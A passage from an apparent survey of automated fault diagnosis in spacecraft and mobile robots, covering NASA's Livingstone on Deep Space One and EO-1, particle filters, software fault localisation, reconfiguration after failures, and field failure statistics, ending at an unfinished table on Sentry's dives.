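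Both searches start with the best candidate, which is either the most probable explanation or the least demanding repair, and use conflicts to skip groups of candidates that share the same contradiction. Williams and Nayak tested this on a simulated, scaled-down Cassini that had to enter orbit around Saturn. The model had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, giving roughly 10^43 combinations. In seven failure scenarios, Livingstone checked 4 to 16 candidates to find the likely causes and 4 to 20 to find a repair. Each search took 1.5 to 6.1 seconds on a workstation of the time.

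It never arrived at a single cause, though, and kept two explanations in six of the scenarios and three in the seventh. Williams and Nayak attribute this to the limited number of sensors on the simulated spacecraft, and note that real spacecraft generally have the same limitation because every sensor adds weight.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space One

Livingstone first flew in May 1999 on the spacecraft Deep Space One, as part of an experiment called Remote Agent. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three programs. A planner turned goals from Earth, such as "thrust for at most 12 hours", into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke each task into commands and sent them to the spacecraft. Livingstone tracked the commands and the sensor readings, and reported the state of the hardware to the executive.

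If something broke, the executive requested a repair from Livingstone and then continued with the same plan. If no repair worked, it put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan from the planner that allowed for the broken part. Deep Space One's conventional fault protection also stayed active. Remote Agent had slightly more sensitive thresholds so that it could act first, but if it was too slow, the conventional protection would shut Remote Agent down and deal with the fault.

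The team originally planned a six-day run. Two months before the flight, the mission's managers ruled that Remote Agent should not switch the camera off because of concerns about temperature. They also limited the ion engine to about 12 hours of thrust. The team therefore planned a two-day run instead. Since real faults might not occur in that time, the team simulated four by feeding false readings to the software. The table combines the accounts in Bernard and colleagues' report and in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

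| Simulated failure | Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The camera would not switch off | Its power switch was permanently stuck on, since repeated commands had no effect | The planner made a new plan that left the camera on and allowed for the power it used |
| An electronics unit stopped communicating | The unit had a fault that a reset could clear | Remote Agent reset the unit |
| A sensor gave a false reading | The sensor was faulty and the device it measured was healthy | Remote Agent did not treat the device as broken |
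| A thruster stopped firing | One of a pair of thruster valves was stuck closed | Remote Agent changed to a control mode that used other thrusters |

In the thruster failure, Livingstone's only evidence was that the spacecraft was pointing slightly the wrong way, which either valve could have caused. Changing the control mode would help whichever valve was stuck, so there was no need to identify the faulty one.

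Remote Agent ran for 29 hours from 17 May and for six more on 21 May. A fault that nobody had simulated caused the gap.

### The fault in the executive

On the morning of 18 May, about 20 hours into the run, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine on schedule. The software was still running and the spacecraft was healthy, but the plan had stopped advancing. The team sent low-level commands to get more information, then ended the run, and by late afternoon they had found the cause.

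The executive consisted of several threads, sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. The programmers had left out a critical section, a stretch of code during which other threads may not interfere. This usually did no harm, but if events happened in one particular order, two threads each waited for a signal from the other and neither could continue. According to Nicola Muscettola of NASA's Ames Research Center, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this happen.

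No model on board covered the fault in the executive's code. The components that Bernard and colleagues list for Livingstone are all physical parts of the spacecraft, such as switches, sensors, thrusters, valves and the ion engine. Livingstone also found no discrepancy, because it based its predictions on the commands that the executive sent. The last command had told the engine to thrust, and the engine was thrusting. A command that the executive never sent produced no prediction, so Livingstone could not detect that it was missing.

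JPL's announcement nevertheless presented the episode as a success for self-diagnosis, and quoted Muscettola as saying that Remote Agent had provided "a list of possible reasons for the bug". Bernard and colleagues give a more modest account, in which people made the diagnosis with the help of Remote Agent's stream of event messages. The messages showed that the executive had stopped executing the plan, and ruled out a deliberate abort or a failure to send just one command.

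The team wrote a fix the same day. The mission's managers did not send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough, so the second run used the faulty code. The executive did not lock up this time, but a message about the ion engine's state was lost between the spacecraft's software and Remote Agent, which made Livingstone's estimate of that state wrong. The team had known this could happen, but had decided that resending the readings at regular intervals was beyond the scope of the experiment. The error was harmless, and Remote Agent completed all its formal objectives.

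The flight showed that Livingstone could run on a real spacecraft with a slow processor and handle faults that its designers had modelled. The two real faults that disrupted the experiment were in software that the model did not cover.

Remote Agent cost $8 million to develop, including $3 million for the flight experiment. Livingstone and its recovery functions were the most stable of the three programs, with 85 of the project's 580 problem reports. But the team found that even a small change to a model required laborious analysis and testing, because parts written under different assumptions could interact. They left some known problems in place and made rules to keep the spacecraft out of situations where those problems would matter.

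### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One

NASA engineers next rewrote Livingstone in C++ and improved how it handled uncertainty. The new version, Livingstone 2, keeps several possible histories of the spacecraft. If a new reading contradicts all the likely histories, it searches back through past commands for a fault that had seemed improbable at the time. In the engine example, it might first diagnose a hung driver. If a reset did not restore the thrust, it could return to the moment when the valve should have opened and generate a history in which the valve had stuck.

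Engineers uploaded Livingstone 2 to EO-1 in September 2004. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, describes the software's models of two cameras and the recorder that stored their images. The team devised 17 scenarios, two normal imaging runs and 15 with one simulated fault each, and Livingstone 2 passed 16 of them.

In one scenario, a camera's cover failed to open because its power supply was dead. Livingstone 2 attributed the failure to the power supply, not the cover, since even a working cover would not open without power. In most scenarios, it produced more than one candidate diagnosis, typically a broken part or a broken sensor on that part. In two of these, later readings ruled out one of the two initial candidates.

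The team then left it running in tests that continued into September 2005. It ran for a total of 143 days, with a longest stretch of 55 days. During that time, no real fault occurred in the equipment it was modelling. It raised two false alarms, both due to timing.

One false alarm occurred when the satellite took images while still sending data to the ground. Livingstone 2 detected the recorder's change of state but did not receive the commands that caused it, so a normal event looked like a fault. The other false alarm ended the 55-day run. The processor was fully loaded, and a program was late in reporting a command to Livingstone 2. According to the log's timestamps, the report that a motor had power arrived about 0.3 seconds before the report of the command to switch it on.

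Two false alarms are not many for a satellite that took roughly 2,100 sets of images over the whole period, or about 15 a day. But if Livingstone 2 had also controlled repairs, rather than only reporting its diagnoses to the ground, each false alarm could have led it to interfere with healthy equipment, and it would have had no real faults to repair.

Hayden and colleagues list other difficulties with timing. A model's prediction of a command's effect is right only once the sensors have registered the effect and the computer has received their readings. Livingstone 2 could not represent these delays, so the team had to add modes for components changing from one state to another, and separate software that waited 8 to 40 seconds for the readings to update. Livingstone 2 also had to start when the satellite was idle, because it could not work out the initial state from the sensors, and a wrong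 assumption about that state would have caused false alarms.

Modelling took more effort than the project could spare. When the satellite's planning software gained seven new activities, the team made only minimal changes to the model because they feared adding more than they could test. Livingstone 2 also could not detect some commands directly. Operators often trigger a stored sequence with a single command, so another program had to list the individual steps before Livingstone 2 could track them.

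The models could represent only distinct states, not continuous quantities, which left out attitude control and most of the power system. This was a serious omission because power problems affect many devices at once, and the 2004 paper calls the power system a good illustration of what this kind of diagnosis can add. It also mentions that a few components on EO-1 had failed, but none that the team had modelled.

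### Why missions did not adopt it

James Kurien, who had worked on both flights, later examined why they did not lead to wider use of the technology. Kurien and R-Moreno (2008), in *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis*, report that no project had adopted it for its operations, and compare its costs, benefits and risks with those of traditional ways of making a spacecraft robust. Kurien and Moreno (2010), in *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, add that they knew of no spacecraft project that had adopted any other form of model-based diagnosis.

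They take a mission that has already flown and estimate the most that a perfect onboard system could have contributed. They then identify the events that must all occur before a real system provides any of that value. They applied this method to NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers and concluded that specific assumptions behind their earlier hopes had been wrong.

Suppose four faults put a spacecraft into safe mode during a mission, and it loses a week of science each time. A system that diagnosed and repaired every fault would save four weeks. If half of the faults are in equipment that the model covers, the software diagnoses 90% of those correctly, and the spacecraft can repair half of the faults it diagnoses, the expected saving is only 4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 weeks. The mission still has to pay for the whole model, and any false alarm that triggers a repair reduces the benefit further.

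The two flights suggest that these factors can be low. On EO-1, no real faults occurred in the modelled equipment. The satellite also had very little spare hardware, so even after a correct diagnosis there would often have been nothing to switch to, and the team did not fly the repair function. Spacecraft with spares can often use them without a sophisticated diagnosis, because a scripted response can also swap one unit for another.

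The simpler methods are also strongest where a fast repair matters most. If a fault occurs during routine operations, safe mode usually protects the spacecraft, and onboard diagnosis saves only the time the ground team would have taken. During an orbit insertion, there is no time to wait for the ground team. But, as Bernard and colleagues acknowledge, engineers already designed critical sequences such as Cassini's arrival at Saturn to tolerate many faults without entering safe mode. Livingstone could have saved money only by replacing this work, and on Deep Space One it ran on top of the existing protection.

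Defenders of model-based diagnosis reasonably argued that it could reduce costs. Writing fault-tolerant sequences by hand is expensive, so missions did it only for critical events. Bernard and colleagues argued that Remote Agent could extend the same protection to the rest of a mission and reduce the need for contact with Earth. Its reasoning programs would stay the same from one spacecraft to the next, so later missions would pay only for new models. These savings depended on later missions adopting Remote Agent, and none did. Hayden and colleagues pointed out that adding rules also becomes harder as their number grows. EO-1 had fewer monitors than its engineers wanted because each one took effort to develop and check against the others. But Hayden and colleagues admitted that nobody had yet built a very large model to show that Livingstone 2 would scale better.

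The defenders' most dramatic example was the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed because its legs jolted as they unfolded. Sensors in the legs registered the jolt as a touchdown, and the software later shut off the engine while the lander was still about 40 metres up. Hayden and colleagues argue that a model linking altitude to touchdown would have exposed the contradiction. They are probably right, but the lander's engineers had already written a requirement to ignore the leg sensors above 40 metres, which was then left out of the software requirements. That rule alone would have saved the lander, and a modeller could have left out the link between altitude and touchdown just as easily. The example is better evidence for checking one measurement against another than for any particular method of doing so.

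Practice has changed little since. In a talk on recovery from failures in space, the software company Galois (2022) described the current approach as going into safe mode and contacting Earth, then carrying out a recovery procedure that people have planned in advance. Research on model-based methods continues, but *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System* (Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT and JPL, still describes rule-based systems as the traditional way to manage a spacecraft's health on board, and wide adoption of model-based methods as still to come.

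Their program, Mini-ME, addresses Livingstone's need for computing power by working out the possible combinations of modes, and the probabilities of moving between them, before the mission starts. The rover's computer then only has to update the probability of each combination as readings arrive. In a simulation of the power system for Endurance, a proposed lunar rover, the researchers added an extra drain on the battery during a drive, and Mini-ME correctly reported a higher load than expected. The model had only two variables with four modes each, or 16 combinations at most. Engineers could not list every combination in advance for a model like Cassini's, which has 10^43 combinations, unless they first divided it into small, nearly independent parts.

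## Diagnosing hardware and software in mobile robots, 2000 to 2024

Livingstone could treat a spacecraft as a set of valves, switches and drivers, each in one of a few modes. A ground robot is harder to model this way because its speed and heading vary continuously and its sensors are noisy. A program that sorted readings into "low", "normal" and "high" could easily miss an encoder that reads 0.2 m/s too fast. The robot's motion also depends on whatever it touches, so a model would have to include the floor and any obstacles to predict how far the robot will move. Firing a thruster in space has much the same effect every time, but a wheel may grip on carpet, slip on wet tiles or be blocked by a chair leg.

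Software makes diagnosis harder because a mobile robot runs many programs at once, for vision, localisation, planning and motor control, and engineers keep changing them, so a model of the software can soon be out of date. Steinbauer and Wotawa (2005), in *Detecting and Locating Faults in the Control Software of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, argue that software this complex is very unlikely to be completely stable, particularly since the hardware, connections and operating system beneath it are also unreliable. A robot working alone must therefore handle software failures during operation.

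### Residuals and fault signatures

Control engineers handle continuous quantities with residuals. The delivery robot has three sources for its turning rate and two for its forward speed, which give it four residuals. Each fault disturbs some residuals but not others, and this pattern is the fault's signature. In the table below, + and − mean that a residual is above or below its normal range, 0 means that it is within the range, and ± means that it could be either above or below.

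| Residual | Left encoder reads high | Right encoder reads high | Gyroscope reads high | Laser matching fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning rate, encoders minus gyroscope | − | + | − | 0 |
| Turning rate, encoders minus laser | − | + | 0 | ± |
| Turning rate, gyroscope minus laser | 0 | 0 | + | ± |
| Forward speed, encoders minus laser | + | + | 0 | ± |

On the bend described earlier, the encoders gave a turning rate of 0 and a speed of 0.5 m/s, while the laser gave 0.4 radians per second and 0.4 m/s. The residuals are −0.4, −0.4, 0 and +0.1, which match the first column of the table. Looking up the fault takes almost no computing, because the designer has already done the reasoning that Reiter's procedure would do on the robot. But the table covers only the faults in its columns, and a combination of faults may need its own column.

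The program would still misdiagnose a slipping wheel, because a left wheel that spins on a wet tile produces the same signature as a left encoder that reads high. With an extra column for slipping, the program would report both possibilities, but it would need another measurement, such as the motor's current, to choose between them.

Noise makes it hard to set the normal range. Suppose each encoder's error has a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s and the gyroscope's noise is negligible. The turning rate calculated from the encoders then has a standard deviation of about 0.028 radians per second. If the limit is three standard deviations, healthy encoders will exceed it in 0.27% of readings, causing a false alarm about every 37 seconds at ten readings a second. Requiring three bad readings in a row would reduce this to one false alarm in about 59 days if the errors were independent, but a bump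 over a door sill can easily spoil three consecutive readings. The same limit would also miss any encoder error smaller than about 0.04 m/s.

In *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre (2015) built a complete fault-handling system around signatures for a Pioneer-3DX, a small two-wheeled robot that made deliveries in an office. They first listed how each software module could fail, the possible causes and severity of each failure, and how the robot could detect it and recover. The list came to 30 faults, and the system used nine modules to detect them.

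Simple checks covered most of the listed faults. A missed deadline revealed 17 and an implausible value revealed nine. Only three needed a model, two in the wheel motors and one in localisation, and the remaining fault was a transmission error. Crestani and colleagues listed the faults they thought of, so the counts may not reflect what goes wrong most often. They left probabilities out of the analysis because a newly designed robot has no failure statistics.

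The robot's response depended on the severity of the fault. For a weak fault, it adjusted a module's settings, and for a medium one, it switched to another way of doing the same task. For a serious fault, it asked an operator for help, or waited if it had lost radio contact. A fatal fault ended the mission.

The team tried all of these responses except the last on a single 75-metre delivery that took under five minutes, with simulated sonar readings and injected faults. Partway along, an unmapped obstacle completely blocked the route. While the robot was avoiding it, the localisation software lost track of the robot's position, and its estimate no longer matched the distance measured by the wheels. The diagnosis program found that the cause could be either a localisation error or slipping wheels. The team had assumed that slipping was negligible over short distances indoors, so the program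 diagnosed a localisation error and switched to relying on the wheel measurements alone.

The two position estimates were far apart, so the switch made the robot start a large, unwanted movement backwards, and the robot requested help. An operator saw the obstacle through the robot's camera and gave the robot its correct position and a new path. The program had correctly diagnosed the localisation failure, but the blocked corridor that caused it was not among the program's candidate diagnoses.

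### Particle filters for rare faults

Some faults show up only over a sequence of readings. A weakening motor, for instance, may pull a robot to one side so gently that no single residual leaves its normal range. *Real-time fault diagnosis* (Verma, Gordon and colleagues, 2004) used particle filters to detect such faults. A particle filter tracks many guesses about the robot's condition at once. Each guess, or particle, consists of a mode m, such as "healthy" or "left motor dead", and continuous values x, such as position and speed.

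The aim is to find the probability of each mode and state given all the readings z so far:

p(m_t, x_t | z_1…z_t) ∝ p(z_t | m_t, x_t) Σ ∫ p(x_t | m_t, x_{t−1}) P(m_t | m_{t−1}) p(m_{t−1}, x_{t−1} | z_1…z_{t−1}) dx_{t−1},

where the sum runs over the possible previous modes. An exact calculation would usually take too long, so the filter approximates it by repeating four steps:

1. It draws a new mode for each particle at random, using the probability of each change, such as a healthy motor dying.
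2. It moves each particle according to the motion model for its mode, with some random variation.
3. It weights each particle by how probable the actual sensor readings would be if that particle were correct.
4. It draws a new set of particles from the old one, with chances proportional to the weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.

The share of particles in a mode is then the estimated probability of that mode.

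Particle filters can be slow to detect rare faults because particles seldom switch to a rare fault mode in the first step of an update. Suppose a motor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing at each time step, and the filter has 1,000 particles and runs ten times a second. When the motor fails, there is only about a 1% chance that at least one particle switches to the failed-motor mode in the same time step. The first switch takes about ten seconds on average, which is long enough for the robot to swerve into a wall.

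A particle that reaches the right mode can still disappear at the fourth step. Until the readings clearly favour the fault, the particle's weight is only about average, which gives it a 37% chance of leaving no copies. More particles would help, but a planetary rover's processor can handle very few in real time.

Thrun, Langford and Verma (2001), in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, proposed a filter that accounts for how harmful it would be to overlook each state. It distributes particles in proportion to r × p, where p is a state's probability and r is its risk. They calculated r automatically from a Markov decision process, a model of how actions change the robot's state and how bad the results are. A dead motor would therefore receive more particles than its probability alone would justify, unlike a burnt-out indicator light.

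Suppose r is 1,000 for a dead motor and 1 for a healthy one. The filter can then move one particle in 100 into the dead-motor mode at each step, instead of one in 100,000, which adds about ten particles to that mode each time. When the program reports probabilities, it divides each particle's weight by r, so the reported probability of a dead motor stays at 1 in 100,000 until the evidence changes. If each new reading is ten times more probable with a dead motor than with a healthy one, five readings raise the chance of a dead motor to about even, which takes half a second at ten readings a second.

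Other versions of the filter reduce computation in different ways. One lets a single particle represent a group of similar faults, such as all the faults on one side of a rover, until the readings justify splitting the group. Another uses particles only for the modes and calculates the continuous values with a formula.

All the methods that Verma and colleagues present need a model of how the robot moves in every normal and faulty mode, which engineers can build from theory, simulation or data from the real robot. The methods can handle a very large number of faults, but only known ones, and for a ground robot this limit matters more than the computing required. If a chair leg blocks the left wheel and no mode represents this, the particles will gather in the known fault that looks most similar, perhaps a dead left motor. The modes' shares of the particles always add up to 100%, so the filter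 can assign near certainty to a cause that fits the readings badly, as long as the others fit worse.

### Locating a failed program

At Graz University of Technology, Steinbauer and Wotawa applied Reiter's theory to the robot's software. Small monitoring programs, called observers, detect failures, and the system uses a model of how the robot's programs depend on one another to find the one responsible. *Real-Time Diagnosis and Repair of Faults of Robot Control Software* (Steinbauer, Mörth and Wotawa, 2005) describes experiments in which the robot located and repaired faults while running. The experiments used the setting of the RoboCup Middle-Size league, a football competition for wheeled robots.

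Weber and Wotawa (2010), in *Combining Runtime Diagnosis and AI-Planning in a Mobile Autonomous Robot*, give a small example. A football robot's vision program reports the positions of objects it sees, and its odometry program reports its movement. A third program, sensor fusion, combines these reports into an estimate of where everything is. The observers check properties of the messages, such as whether at least one message has appeared on a channel within a certain time. The model then needs only three rules:

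- If vision is healthy, its messages appear.
- If odometry is healthy, its messages appear.
- If sensor fusion is healthy and either kind of message appears, the combined estimate appears.

Suppose the robot monitors only the last channel, and the combined estimate stops appearing. Reiter's method gives two minimal diagnoses. Either sensor fusion has failed, or vision and odometry have both failed. Monitoring one more channel could show which is correct. If vision messages were still arriving, sensor fusion would have had input, so sensor fusion itself must have failed.

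The rules don't describe how vision or sensor fusion works, so the model stays small and need not change when a new vision algorithm is added. A later system learned its model by observing the messages between programs, and its developers tried it on three different robots. But such a simple model mainly catches crashes, frozen programs and major computing errors. An observer would have caught the false timestamps in the overflow example only if somebody had set it to check that timestamps kept increasing.

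The robot repairs the software by restarting every program that occurs in any minimal diagnosis, here all three. Restarting a healthy program causes a short interruption, whereas further diagnosis might take longer. Weber and Wotawa acknowledge that a restart doesn't fix the underlying bug and that the program may fail again at once. If it does, the robot shuts it down permanently and continues without it. This is possible only if the programs are largely independent and share no memory.

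Weber and Wotawa thought it hardly possible to correct the source code while the robot was running. Researchers now study repair as well as diagnosis. *RoboDx* (2026), a paper on both for robot software, cites Reiter's theory alongside recent work on automated program repair and software-engineering agents.

### Failures that cause other failures

A restart also fails if the fault is outside the software, as with the loose cable. Steinbauer and Wotawa (2013) give the example of a bad connector that makes a program crash again after every restart. A diagnosis system that models only software cannot trace these crashes to the connector.

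Graz University of Technology's project *Model Based Runtime Diagnosis for Autonomous Mobile Systems*, which ran from 2005 to 2007, therefore aimed to represent hardware and software in one model. In the project description's example, a robot with a broken camera should switch to another sensor, such as a laser scanner, and perhaps to software that suits it. If only the camera's driver has failed, restarting the driver and the programs that depend on it is enough. The vision program stops receiving images in both cases, so the robot must tell the two faults apart to choose the right repair.

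A failure that spreads also changes the relative probabilities of different diagnoses, as would a power supply shared by the gyroscope and the laser. If vision, odometry and sensor fusion each have a 1% chance of failing independently, a failure of sensor fusion alone is about 100 times as likely as a failure of both vision and odometry. But if vision and odometry receive their data through the same USB hub, which also has a 1% chance of failing, the two explanations are about equally likely.

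*Diagnosing Dependent Failures in the Hardware and Software of Mobile Autonomous Robots* (Weber and Wotawa, 2007) addressed this problem. The Graz group later recorded which failures can cause others in a failure dependency graph. A program can use the graph to trace several failures back to one and plan repairs accordingly. In the example, it would reset the hub before restarting vision and odometry. The group tried the method on a larger robot control program and reported that it worked in practice. Engineers still have to identify the links themselves, and if they miss one, such as two programs competing for the same memory, the resulting failures would seem unrelated.

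A robot can fail because of its settings even when all its hardware and software work. For example, it may not get through doors because its safety margin is set a few centimetres too wide. *CaRE* (2023) describes a way to find such misconfigurations from data. The robot carries out a mission under many settings while a program records results such as energy use and mission success. The program uses these records to learn a causal model, a graph of which settings influence which results. It then traces the paths that lead to a poor result and ranks the settings by their average causal effect.

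The researchers tested the method on two kinds of wheeled robot, Husky and Turtlebot 3, in simulation and on physical machines. The method learns from many runs, so it is more useful to engineers preparing a robot than to a robot that is already stuck.

### Driving with a broken motor

The Graz researchers also worked on a drive that reconfigures itself after a fault. The drive uses a general model of its wheels and motors to monitor itself and, if a motor breaks, to work out how the robot can still reach its destination. Higher-level software, such as the path planner, has to change its behaviour only if the damage is serious.

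A robot with four omnidirectional wheels, one on each side, shows why this can work. The wheels have small rollers around the rim, so they can also slide sideways. The robot has four motors but only three kinds of motion, since it can move forwards, move sideways and turn. If one motor fails and its wheel still rolls freely, the other three can produce any combination of these motions. The drive software only has to calculate new wheel speeds, and the planner can work as before.

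If the wheel seizes instead, the robot can no longer move in that wheel's rolling direction without turning. It can still drive along the wheel's axle and turn, much like an ordinary two-wheeled robot, so it can reach any position by a longer route if the planner allows for the restriction. The robot must also diagnose whether the dead wheel is free or stuck, because the correct speeds for the other wheels depend on it. The delivery robot can't compensate for a lost motor in this way, since its two motors control only two kinds of motion to begin with.

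### Planning around what no longer works

If a component is permanently lost, the planner must account for the loss, or it will keep producing plans the robot cannot carry out. Weber and Wotawa address this with a capability graph, which links each component to what it makes possible. The three programs for vision, odometry and sensor fusion together provide an estimate of the robot's surroundings. This estimate and the ability to command the wheels together make controlled motion possible. If sonar data is also available, the robot can move while avoiding obstacles.

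After each failed repair, the diagnosis system reports which components are still usable, and a simple chain of rules derives the robot's remaining capabilities from them. Every action in the planner's model has two sets of preconditions, one about the world and one about capabilities. To kick the ball, for example, the robot must have the ball and be in position, and it must have a working kicker and controlled motion. An ordinary planner can handle both sets.

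The case study used the control software of a real football robot, with a simulator in place of the hardware and the pitch. Weber and Wotawa made three components crash one after another and prevented each from restarting. The system correctly identified the failed component every time.

- The sonar failed while the robot was on its way to the ball. The planner found a new plan for the same goal, scoring, in which the robot did everything more slowly.
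- The kicker failed next. Scoring was now impossible, so the planner chose a less valuable goal and sent the robot to defend, by standing between the ball and its own goal.
- When sensor fusion failed, no goal remained within reach.

The robot's performance fell in steps, as graceful degradation requires. But the slow actions existed only because Weber and Wotawa had noticed that every normal action depended on sonar and had written slower versions in case it failed. They let these versions run without obstacle avoidance, reasoning that a slow collision does little damage. Crestani and colleagues' robot also lost its sonar during the office delivery and continued without obstacle avoidance until its bumper detected a collision. The designers of both systems had decided in advance to give up some safety to keep the mission going.

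Losing a component can also leave a robot able to act but unable to check the result. The football robot can grab the ball using only controlled motion and obstacle avoidance, but it needs an infrared sensor to detect whether it has succeeded. Weber and Wotawa therefore proposed ways to determine which capabilities the robot needs to monitor a plan.

Hernández, Bermejo-Alonso and Sanz (2018), in *A self-adaptation framework based on functional knowledge for augmented autonomy in robots*, put this kind of decision into a metacontroller, a program that controls the robot's control software. Its model lists the functions the mission needs, such as localisation, and one or more designs for each function. Each design specifies the components and settings it needs and has a confidence value. For example, a localisation design that uses accurate laser data has a confidence of 1, and one that uses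 poorer data and a compass has 0.9.

They tested it on a Pioneer robot that had to follow a route through their laboratory. In its normal configuration, the robot used a laser scanner to localise itself and detect obstacles. In the alternative, it used a Kinect depth camera, combined compass readings with odometry, and drove more slowly because its view of obstacles was less detailed.

When the laser's driver failed, the metacontroller first restarted it, which was enough if the fault was temporary. If the restart failed, the metacontroller marked the laser as unavailable and worked upwards through the model. The current design for detecting obstacles could not work without the laser, so localisation and navigation failed too. The metacontroller then chose the available designs with the highest confidence and started the components they needed.

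| Configuration | Average time to complete the route, six trials |
|---|---|
| Laser throughout | 177.2 s |
| Depth camera and compass throughout | 379.0 s |
| Laser fails permanently, metacontroller switches | 256.2 s |

Reconfiguration took 11.4 seconds on average. The failure delayed the robot by about 79 seconds compared with a healthy run, but without reconfiguration it might have ended the mission. The standard deviation for runs with a failure was about 50 seconds, so six trials give only a rough estimate of the delay.

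The metacontroller detected the failure by looking for known error patterns in the components' log messages. This works for a driver that reports its own failure, but a laser with a dirty window might return false distances without logging an error. Hernández and colleagues say that the approach scales well because engineers can add a new component or failure by changing only the model. NASA's engineers had the same hope for Livingstone, but found that the model took the most effort. Engineers must also design each alternative configuration, and the robot needs a spare way of sensing or acting to use it.

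Planning can help with the diagnosis itself. *Using Platform Models for a Guided Explanatory Diagnosis Generation for Mobile Robots* assumes that most failures in carrying out a plan come from the robot's hardware. The method models each hardware component as a state machine and adds versions of the robot's actions for different faults. For example, "pick up the cup" might have a normal version and one in which the gripper fails to close.

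A planner searches for sequences of normal and faulty actions that would explain what the robot has observed, and returns several of the best. If the cup is missing from the table where the robot should have put it, the gripper may never have closed, or it may have opened too early. The robot then tests these explanations, for example by looking at the place where it picked up the cup. This works well for failures that nobody saw happen. But if a person has taken the cup, a search limited to hardware faults will wrongly attribute the missing cup to the gripper. Methods for correcting a robot's wrong beliefs about the world must therefore consider such events too.

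### Generating architectures that can be certified

Engineers designed most of these systems separately, each with its own models and division of the software. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner argued in 2022 that a program should instead generate robot architectures from formal models. They called for a meta-architecture, which describes a family of architectures. An engineer would use a robotics modelling language to specify what a particular robot must do. The generator would then produce an architecture that meets these requirements, with the planning, monitoring and reasoning functions the robot needs, and translate it into working software.

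The purpose is certification, which a committee of the US National Research Council defined as assuring that a product or process has certain stated properties and recording them in a certificate. The committee held that testing alone is not enough evidence when a system must be highly dependable, and that developers must also analyse it. With a formal model, a program can do part of this analysis. It might prove that the delivery robot's motors always stop within half a second of the last laser scan. If every step from model to code preserves that property, the finished software has it too, and an inspector can trace the requirement to the component that fulfils it.

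Any such guarantee could establish only that the software does what the model specifies, given certain assumptions about the hardware and surroundings. Those assumptions might not hold in a particular hospital. For example, a certified robot could still be stopped by a locked door if its model did not include locks.

Some of the necessary tools exist. RobMoSys, a European project, developed models for building robot software from reusable parts, and HIPPO, from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, generates both executable code and code for verification from a single specification. But a person using these tools still writes most of the robot's control logic. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner want robots to gradually take over this work by deriving their behaviour from descriptions of what actions do. This would make certification harder, because the certificate would have to cover behaviour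 that nobody had written at the time of certification. They acknowledge that guarantees become more expensive as robots become more autonomous.

The proposal rests on a review of earlier research. It contains no generator, experiment or certified robot, and leaves the modelling to future work. The review omits fault tolerance, reconfiguration and graceful degradation to save space, although a dependable robot would need all three. According to the proposal, building on existing tools would take "arguably minimal effort". That seems optimistic, given how much work the models for single spacecraft required.

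The same group described a related prototype in *A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots* (Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and colleagues, 2024). They point out that the layers of a robot's software usually handle faults separately, although some problems become apparent only when information from several layers is combined. For example, a motor controller may detect that a wheel is hard to turn while the planner detects that the robot arrived late, and only the two together suggest that something is dragging on the robot. The prototype passes observations and diagnoses between the layers to deal with failed actions, uncertain observations and events missing from the model. It does not implement the generator or the certification proposed in 2022.

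## What breaks in the field: failure records from 2002 to 2026

Designers of a new robot have no failure statistics for it, but records from robots already in use can partly substitute for them. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida began publishing such records in the early 2000s, mostly for ground robots used in search and rescue and by the military.

### Ground robots in the early 2000s

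Carlson and Murphy used two standard measures from manufacturing. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is a robot's operating hours divided by the number of failures in them. Availability is the share of time in which the robot is ready for use. If each failure puts the robot out of service until somebody repairs it, then

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR),

where MTTR is the mean time to repair, including any wait for parts. A robot that works for 24 hours between failures and takes six hours to repair has an availability of 80%.

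The robots in the early records did much worse. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covered 13 robots of seven models over two years and reported a mean time between failures (MTBF) of eight hours. Availability, the share of time the robots were ready for work, was below 50%. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) added two robots and a third year of data, and reported an MTBF of 24 hours and an availability of 54%.

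Carlson and colleagues warned against using these averages to predict failures, because the times between failures and the times to repair varied so widely. For example, a robot that fails five times in its first five hours and then runs for another 115 without failing has an MTBF of 24 hours, the same as a robot that fails every 24 hours. Only the first could be trusted with a three-day job, once its early faults were fixed.

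The causes of failure also varied. In the 2003 data, the platform itself accounted for 42% of failures in field robots and the control system for 29%. A year later, the control system was the most common source, at 32%. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), including the rescue work at the World Trade Center and eight field tests run from Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. In one study, half of the failures came from effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, while in another, 54% came from the control system. A diagnosis program using fault probabilities from either study could therefore have checked the wrong parts of a different robot.

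Across the ten studies, the mean time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours, and one robot programme recorded 35 failures in 32 days. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, notes that the range depends on what counts as a failure. People could repair two-thirds of the failures in two of the thesis's datasets in the field, but in another dataset, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until somebody repaired it.

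These records contain little information about autonomy. Two of the common causes of failure in the 2005 review were limited radio range and too little bandwidth for video, which matter most when a person drives the robot remotely. Localisation and planning software had few opportunities to fail on remotely driven robots.

### Sentry's 445 dives

A much larger record comes from Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution uses to survey the deep sea. Its dives typically last 12 to 24 hours, and its operators write a report on each one. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed 445 dives, covering about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 km. To their knowledge, no published analysis of robot failures uses a larger set of real deployments.

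| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
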